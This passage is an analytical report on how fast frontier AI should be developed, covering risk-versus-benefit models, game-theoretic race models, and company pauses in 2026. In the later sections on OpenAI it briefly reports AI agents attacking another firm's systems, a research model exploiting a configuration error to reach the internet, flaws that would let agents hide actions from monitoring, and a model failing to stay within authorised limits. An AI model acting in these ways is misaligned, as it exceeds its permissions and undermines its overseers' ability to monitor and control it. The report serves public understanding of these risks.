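With risk aversion (γ) of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. Halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. So for anyone with ordinary risk aversion, the case for gambling on AI depends mostly on how much it improves medicine. The improvement assumed here is large, since halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

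If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero, because there is more future to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Probably few people who care about future generations would accept that trade. Jones counts total years of life, so longer lives can make up for a high chance of extinction.

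He also points out that his model leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer, and that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a critic in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the model therefore greatly overvalues risky options.

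### Counting the deaths that delay allows

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure most of what kills them. In this analogy, the patient should not refuse the operation forever, but need not have it today, because a better surgeon may become available.

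He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would be 33%. The 97% is also very sensitive to how people value the distant future. If they discount later years of life by 3% a year, as Bostrom does in several of his calculations, it drops to about 44%.

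When waiting is possible, the best time to launch depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which lowers their chance of living to see a successful launch by 2.5% of 80%, or two points. The gain and the loss are about equal, and Bostrom calculates a best wait of 8 months. If the initial risk is 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, and the best wait is 9.4 years. If research makes no progress, waiting has no benefit, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching.

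The 2.5% annual risk of death is a serious weakness in Bostrom's model. He gets it by assuming that someone with 40 years left has the same chance of dying every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the lower rate, the 8-month wait becomes about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the model still greatly overstates the harm of a short delay.

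His practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on another assumption, that safety research will go much faster once researchers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. If people could choose when to build AGI and when to launch it, they would do best to build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. At his assumed rates of progress, the risk at launch would still be about 10%.

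This would be poor advice if safety research depended more on time than on access to the finished system, or if the system were already dangerous in the laboratory. It also requires the developer to stop just when launching would be most profitable. Bostrom acknowledges that a developer with only a few months' lead has little room to stop.

He also considers tests that give some information about the danger. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the results, without fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results make further waiting less worthwhile. These benefits disappear if nobody is willing to postpone a launch after a bad result.

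### The case for speed

The main moral argument for speed is Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths. By Bostrom's figures, if an advanced AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would allow about 31 million deaths that it could have prevented. Faster economic growth is another argument for speed. Consumption doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, but in 7 years at 10%. Doubling 28 years sooner matters far more to a family without clean water or a reliable doctor than to a rich one.

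A capable and obedient AI system might also help to protect people from other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, therefore argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of catastrophe only if the risk from AI is high compared with the risk from everything else. A country that slows down alone may also leave a hostile rival with the most powerful systems, in which case its caution would not have made anyone safer.

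Together these make a good case against delay for its own sake, but a weaker one for launching superintelligence soon, because many of the gains may not require it. Most supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to keep building AI for medicine, and Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing from any other source would make a much longer wait worthwhile. But he doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through trials before they reach most patients.

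In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for independent tests of frontier models and for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous ones, much as it can with unsafe aircraft. But he fears that regulators will be too slow to approve what AI produces. A new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process, and he proposes that agencies decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He also wants to slow job losses, to give people time to adapt.

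The approval figures suggest that speeding up drug approval would be a better way to save lives than hurrying frontier models. If better procedures safely cut two years from approval, patients would get a new drug earlier even if a one-year pause had delayed its discovery. A faster model would help patients very little if its drug candidates only added to the backlog awaiting approval.

Some people support pacing because they want rapid progress. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This may mean that an accident could delay progress for much longer than the precautions that would have prevented it. Suppose a rushed launch has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, after which governments ban further work for five years. The expected delay is 1.5 years, so a one-year pause that removes the danger is faster. If the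 chance of disaster is only 10%, the expected delay is half a year and the pause is slower.

The argument therefore holds only if there is a real chance of a disaster that leads to a long halt, and if a pause would make that disaster much less likely. Bostrom lists several reasons to doubt the second condition. A pause may come too early for researchers to learn much, or may add paperwork without reducing danger. It may push work into military programmes or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may jump when it ends, giving people less time to adapt than steady development would have. And a temporary pause may become permanent. These objections are strongest against long or badly designed pauses, and much weaker against a leading developer using part of its lead to run tests.

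### Whose preferences count

The best pace may differ from person to person. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. The limit rises to 4% for someone with half the average consumption and falls to about 0.8% for someone with twice the average. Age also matters, because a healthy 25-year-old has time to wait for a safer launch and a 90-year-old probably doesn't.

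Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worse off, who include the old, the sick and the poor, favours an earlier launch. One reply is that people over 70 have already had a full life, so the young, who have more to lose from a failed launch, should come first. Bostrom answers that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

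Bostrom's calculations count only people alive now, which the mathematician Olle Häggström regards as the paper's central fault. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström points out that Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the future, and complains that Bostrom has published the argument for haste while leaving the other side for later. Bostrom openly states that he counts only living people and says that the paper alone doesn't support any particular policy, but Häggström worries that policymakers will use it as if it did.

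Including future people can greatly change Bostrom's answer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers to humanity's survival during the wait. Suppose those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If only humanity's survival matters, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with Bostrom's 8 months for the same AI risk. The difference comes from replacing each person's chance of dying with humanity's chance of dying out. Binder still found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more.

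Häggström's other objection is about consent. He thinks most people would laugh at accepting a serious risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that a planner who overrides them because they would benefit according to a model is being paternalistic. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it, but he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Requiring majority support seems reasonable for a decision that could kill people who had no part in it, but it leaves open who should speak for the 170,000 people who die each day while the majority decides.

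Opinion polls are only a rough guide to what people would consent to, because much depends on the wording. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. People could give this answer whether they expect that agreement next year or never, so it shows support for a safety requirement more than for any particular pace. A poll of Americans also can't establish the worldwide majority that Häggström asks for.

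A more useful question would state the downsides of both delay and haste. For example, a pollster could ask whether people would accept waiting two more years for new medical treatments if that halved a 10% risk of catastrophe, and vary the delay and the risk. Half the sample should read about the treatments first and half about the catastrophe, to show how much the order affects the answers.

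## How to test whether competition forces everyone to hurry

A pace that suits nearly everyone may still be out of reach if each developer has a reason to go faster. The usual worry is that every developer would prefer that all go slowly, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do. If so, good intentions won't slow development. Either part of this claim could be false. Some developers may not want a general slowdown, and others may be hurrying only because they expect their rivals to hurry.

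### Two payoff tables

The claim that competition forces everyone to hurry describes what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute this picture to people who want their country to reach AGI first. They argue that the real situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter goes for the stag if he trusts his partner to do the same, and otherwise settles for a hare.

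| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Developer's payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Cautious | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Cautious | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival is cautious gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. In the stag hunt, a developer does better by matching its rival, so racing is the better choice only if the rival races.

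The right policy depends on which set of payoffs is true. In a stag hunt, a developer will hold back if it has good evidence that its rivals are doing the same, so inspections may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race despite that evidence, so someone has to penalize racing. With the payoffs above, a penalty of 1.5 units would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 units would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did.

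Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three payoffs to get from one set to the other. They lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely and leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of ability. They then lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. A small lead may not bring a decisive military advantage, and rivals can steal the model, copy it or sabotage the data centre. Finally, they raise the payoff from mutual caution from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could also share safety research and reduce the risk of war.

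Only the last of these changes produces a stag hunt. Making a mutual race worse doesn't change the order of the payoffs. If a lone race is worth 3, racing and caution are equally good against a cautious rival, but racing is still better against a racing one. The conclusion therefore depends on how much countries would gain from cooperating, which is much of what people disagree about. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached it without assuming a larger gain from cooperation. If a country that races alone also runs a serious risk of catastrophe, its payoff might fall below 3.

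They do not say whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race too.

Even in a stag hunt, caution requires some trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so caution is better when *p* is above one third. If mutual caution were worth 3.5 instead of 5, *p* would have to be above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful, so their table doesn't show how much trust is needed. With more rivals, a developer needs more trust in each one. If one racer among four rivals is enough to remove the benefit of caution, and each rival decides independently, a developer needs to be at least 76% sure of each of them to have a one-third chance that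 all four are cautious.

Some developers may fit neither set of payoffs. Someone who agrees with Marc Andreessen that delay causes deaths might prefer that everyone race than that everyone be cautious. Competition isn't forcing such a developer to hurry, because they would do so even if every rival offered to stop.

### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

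Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus the enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for that team as a disaster.

The case of two teams is short enough to work out. Suppose both know that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity. It has no reason to cut its safety that far as long as

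*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The most safety the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Halving the enmity would double the safety level to 0.2.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks, not fewer, when they know where they stand. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

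| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about any team's capabilities can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. Usually it wouldn't, so they keep more of their precautions. When capabilities are public, two teams that find they are close cut almost all their precautions, and the extra care a team takes when it is far ahead doesn't make up for this.

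The chance of disaster also rises with the number of teams. If the teams are uninformed and enmity is 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. It falls when skill matters more than risk-taking in deciding who wins.

In this model, each team chooses its level of safety once and learns what the others chose only after the race is over. This describes a final sprint fairly well, but it is a poor description of companies that release a new model every few months and watch each other closely.

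### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing. The paper studies two firms that can change speed at any time, and examines when firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them.

In the model, a firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

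Let α be the yearly growth in a firm's profits from its own progress at full speed, β the yearly loss from its rival's progress at full speed, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the yearly risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level with safety won't keep pacing, and racing is stable.
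- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both pacing and racing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

For example, suppose α is 30%, β is 20% and safety research moves at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Pacing can last only if the yearly risk is at least 5%, which equals the growth the firms give up by pacing. A permanent race stops being stable when the risk exceeds 15%.

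When the risk of disaster is below 5%, both firms earn more from a mutual race than from mutual pacing, so competition isn't forcing them to race against their interests. The public may still object, because the firms in the model count only their own lost future profits as the cost of a disaster. By the reasoning of Charles Jones's model, people who value a year of life at six years of consumption should accept only a risk below 1% a year in exchange for five extra percentage points of growth. If the risk were 3%, the firms would prefer to race, and a government that wanted to protect the public would have to stop them.

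The middle case is the most interesting for the claim about competition. Suppose the risk is 10% a year, firms discount future profits by 15% a year, and each firm must choose one speed and keep it forever. Each firm's future profits would then be worth the following multiples of its current annual profits.

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm always paces** | 10 | 3.3 |
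| **Firm always races** | 20 | 6.7 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't necessarily force everyone to hurry. Pacing can last because the rival can respond when the other firm speeds up. If it starts to race immediately, breaking the slowdown brings 6.7 instead of 10.

However, a mutual race is also stable, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only makes itself poorer. Both firms would prefer pacing, but they need a way to begin it together.

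The firms also need to start pacing themselves early enough. If capability is already ahead, they have to pause until safety catches up, while their profits stand still and the risk continues. With the numbers above, pausing is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 3.2 years; otherwise they do better to race. Faster safety research means the firms give up less profit by slowing down. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, pacing could last at a yearly risk of 2% instead of 5%.

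### How long cheating stays hidden

A firm's rivals see the models it releases, but often not the more capable ones it uses internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a firm makes progress internally and when that progress becomes public and starts to earn money. A firm that breaks the slowdown can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts to race.

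In the example with a 10% risk, pacing can continue despite a lag of up to about 5.8 years. With a 6% risk, the limit falls to about one year, because the firms have less to lose from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an embedded evaluator report on their internal progress, since a rival could then respond sooner.

That advice is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the effect of information depends on what teams can do with it. If teams choose only once, a team that knows a rival is close can work out how much safety it has to sacrifice to win. If teams can keep responding, they can punish a rival that hurries, and the prospect of punishment discourages rivals from speeding up. A planner therefore has more reason to make progress visible early on, when firms still have time to respond, than in a final sprint. It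 may also help to publish whether each developer is keeping to an agreed limit without publishing how close the developers are to each other.

A simpler game isolates the effect of delay in detecting cheating. Its payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. In each period, each of two developers gets 3 if both are cautious, 5 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Both start out cautious, and each will race forever once it discovers that the other has cheated by racing. If discovery takes *k* periods, the cheater gets 5 for *k* periods and 1 in every later period.

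Let *d* be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. Caution is at least as good as cheating if

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − *d*^*k*) + 1 × *d*^*k*,

where the two weights are the shares of total value that fall before and after discovery. This simplifies to *d*^*k* ≥ 0.5. In other words, a payoff at the time of discovery must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. If racing alone brought 9 instead of 5, it would have to be worth at least three quarters as much.

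| Periods before discovery | Lowest discount factor if racing alone brings 5 | Lowest discount factor if it brings 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The discount factor *d* reflects both impatience and the chance that the game ends. Suppose a period is a month and there is a 10% chance each month that some developer gains a permanent advantage, after which nobody can punish it. Then *d* can't be above 0.9, even for a perfectly patient developer. Caution survives if cheating takes six months to discover, since 0.9^6 is 0.53, but not if it takes seven, since 0.9^7 is 0.48. So it also matters here whether AGI would give its owner lasting dominance, because a developer that expects to win outright before anyone notices its cheating has no reason to fear its rivals' response.

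Detecting cheating quickly doesn't help much if the detection is unreliable. If there is a 2% chance each month that a developer wrongly concludes that its rival has cheated, the chance of a race starting within two years is 38%, even when everyone keeps their word. The developers could agree on a milder punishment, such as racing for three months and then returning to caution, but that would also make cheating more attractive.

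### What people do when they play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work. Each player ran a company competing with one other player's. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned more that round.

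A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end got a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

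The maximum risk changes the type of game. The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length of a game under these rules, if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the risk is 10%, racing is better whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more if they both race than if they both stay safe. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs have the order of a stag hunt. However, players could mix their choices, which made choosing Unsafe much more tempting than it appears from the table. In the 90% version, a player who chose Unsafe in only one round out of nine would beat a rival who always chose Safe, at a risk of only 10%. That player would earn about 99 units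 on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

Players chose Unsafe often in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also predicted that people's general taste for risk would matter, and found no evidence of that either. They added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved. It took somewhat more risks than the other two groups. (One caption in the preprint gives the opposite direction, but the regression results and the discussion agree on this one.)

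The rival's last move mattered more. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high as after the rival chose Safe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it 70% of the time. Some of this difference may not be a response to the rival, because some pairs may have been more aggressive from the start. In the analysis the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and this increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

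The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For each step a player was behind, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the round before. Even this result could easily be due to chance when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn that the regressions don't show that one round's choices caused the next round's.

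The most useful result is that people tended to match their rivals' caution. This fits the idea that caution depends on what others do, and gives some reason to think that both a slowdown and a race could sustain themselves. But the experiment can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a rival. To test that, the researchers would need another group that played alone for the same rewards.

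### What risk experts expect

Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to estimate how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do by 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems to win a race.

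The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the most severe risks on the list. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as before, and a 7% chance with pragmatic and cost-effective precautions. This was one of the largest reductions for any of the 24 risks, so the experts do not seem to think a dangerous race is unavoidable.

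But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions. One expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a binding treaty, and only the treaty would change a developer's payoffs much. The estimates are also hard to compare with forecasts of extinction, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of just over $100 billion. The panelists work on AI risk and rated only the risks they knew about, so they were probably more worried than most experts. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

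Saeri and colleagues attribute the danger to a collective action problem. A developer that slows down to work on safety bears the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to society. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the developers themselves would be better off if they all slowed down. If most of the benefit goes to other people, developers may have little reason to agree on a slowdown even when they trust each other completely. In that case only governments could bring about a slowdown. The experts rated governments and regulators, along with the developers of general-purpose models, as highly responsible for dealing with most of the risks.

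### From players to firms and states

Players in a laboratory experiment know the rules, the payoffs and the exact risk, but AI companies disagree about all of these, and their disagreement can start a race. If one firm thinks the yearly risk is 12% and its rival thinks the same risk is 2%, the first will want to slow down and the second won't. Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that both firms know the true risk and can see how far capability is ahead of safety.

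Another difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could kill people who had no part in the race. This might make real developers more careful, because they would suffer from their rivals' mistakes, or less careful, because holding back wouldn't protect them.

Firms and states also have options that the players lacked. A company can merge with a rival, sue it or lobby for a law that binds both. A state can sign a treaty, restrict chip exports or attack a data centre. A company's investors can replace a cautious chief executive, and its staff can leave if they think it is reckless. Online volunteers playing a short game don't answer to shareholders, voters or generals. Their choices show that people can end up racing under certain rules, but not how often a board or a government would.

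The best evidence will therefore come from what developers do. One test is whether a developer supports a strict limit that applies equally to everyone. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, a developer would rather everyone were cautious than everyone raced, so it should want such a limit. If it opposes one, it may prefer the race, or it may doubt that anyone would enforce the limit on its rivals. Asking what enforcement it would accept can help separate these reasons. A developer that rejects every version of the limit probably isn't being forced to hurry.

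Another test is how a company responds when a rival verifiably slows down. Slowing down in return suggests a stag hunt, or a repeated game in which the company fears the rival would speed up again. Speeding up suggests it sees a chance to win. Planners need to check for other explanations, because a company may also slow down when it runs short of chips or finds a fault in its new model. A slowdown is better evidence if the company announced beforehand that it would match its rivals, and if it speeds up again when they do.

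## How companies and governments have acted under competition

If rivalry decides how fast AI develops, a company that has fallen behind is likely to hurry, and a leading company is unlikely to slow down alone. Google's releases in the autumn of 2026 fit the first prediction. The second fits less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most capable models without waiting for rivals to agree.

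### Decisions in favour of speed

Anthropic made the clearest concession to competition. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, had committed it to pause if it could not make its next models safe enough. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, that commitment no longer applies when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Both versions are public, and Anthropic lost little except trust by making the change. Some supporters said they had never intended the old policy to bring about a voluntary pause. Critics answered that Anthropic now only has to write a safety argument that it finds convincing itself.

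Google was behind its competitors. It had released no flagship model since Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it never released the Gemini 3.5 Pro it had announced for June. BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap* reports that the new head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wanted to release an early version of Gemini 4 "as soon as possible". Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September with restricted access. On 10 November it made a second model, Carbon, available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Eight days later it introduced Neon, a cheaper model for coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) adds a third November model, Hydrogen, and describes Carbon as the company's most powerful.

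These public dates don't show whether Google cut any testing to meet them, or whether it sped up because others had slowed down. Demis Hassabis was already reporting "great progress" on Gemini 4 when he stepped down as head of DeepMind in August, so Google would probably have released it in the autumn anyway. But the releases show that pauses at two leading companies did not stop a third from catching up.

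President Trump made it his policy not to slow AI development. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI. That same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can yet measure the harm from refusing limits, because it depends on accidents that may never happen. It is also unclear whether competition led him to refuse limits. His response to a limit that also bound China would be better evidence.

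### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it paused because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and its upcoming model Astra showed signs of dangerous hacking ability.

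OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how large they were. It did estimate that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Outsiders could not check how long the pause lasted, but they could see that it did not delay Astra for long. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement.

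OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and stopped them from using tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October.

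OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's September statement would have believed training was still paused, and a rival that had slowed in response would have been holding back alone. This is a small example of the lag that makes slowdowns fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

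The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public can confirm only that the model did not appear. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost revenue. The loss may have been modest, because by late October observers were already waiting for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

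These decisions are good evidence that a leading company can sometimes stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for the public's sake, because a company whose agents break into other firms' computers also risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The two training pauses totaled 25 days, which is short compared with a lead of several months.

Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic took a similar step that summer, pausing training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. Both companies attributed their pauses to problems with their own models, so neither pause is evidence that a developer will slow down because a rival has.

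### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic announced its next slowdown on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive said the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend), according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

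Anthropic has described how it is using the time. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The second group is only about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but it includes some senior technical leaders. The company was also setting up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

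The competitive effect of the delay is harder to establish. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12% to 23% of a six- to twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

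Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its share prospectus, so releasing a model late could be expensive. The article adds that quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, but the summer pause may have had little to do with this. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to strong competition from Astra.

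The technology newsletter Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October as a risk to investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and after the listing presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Meanwhile the company kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

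The prospectus supports the company's account more than this suggests. A false statement in it would expose Anthropic to legal action, which is why even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. Anthropic had also given this account five weeks before the essay, when admitting a delay could only make the shares less attractive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company warned investors such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The two accounts differ slightly. The prospectus described a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model from theft, and the essay added alignment as a reason.

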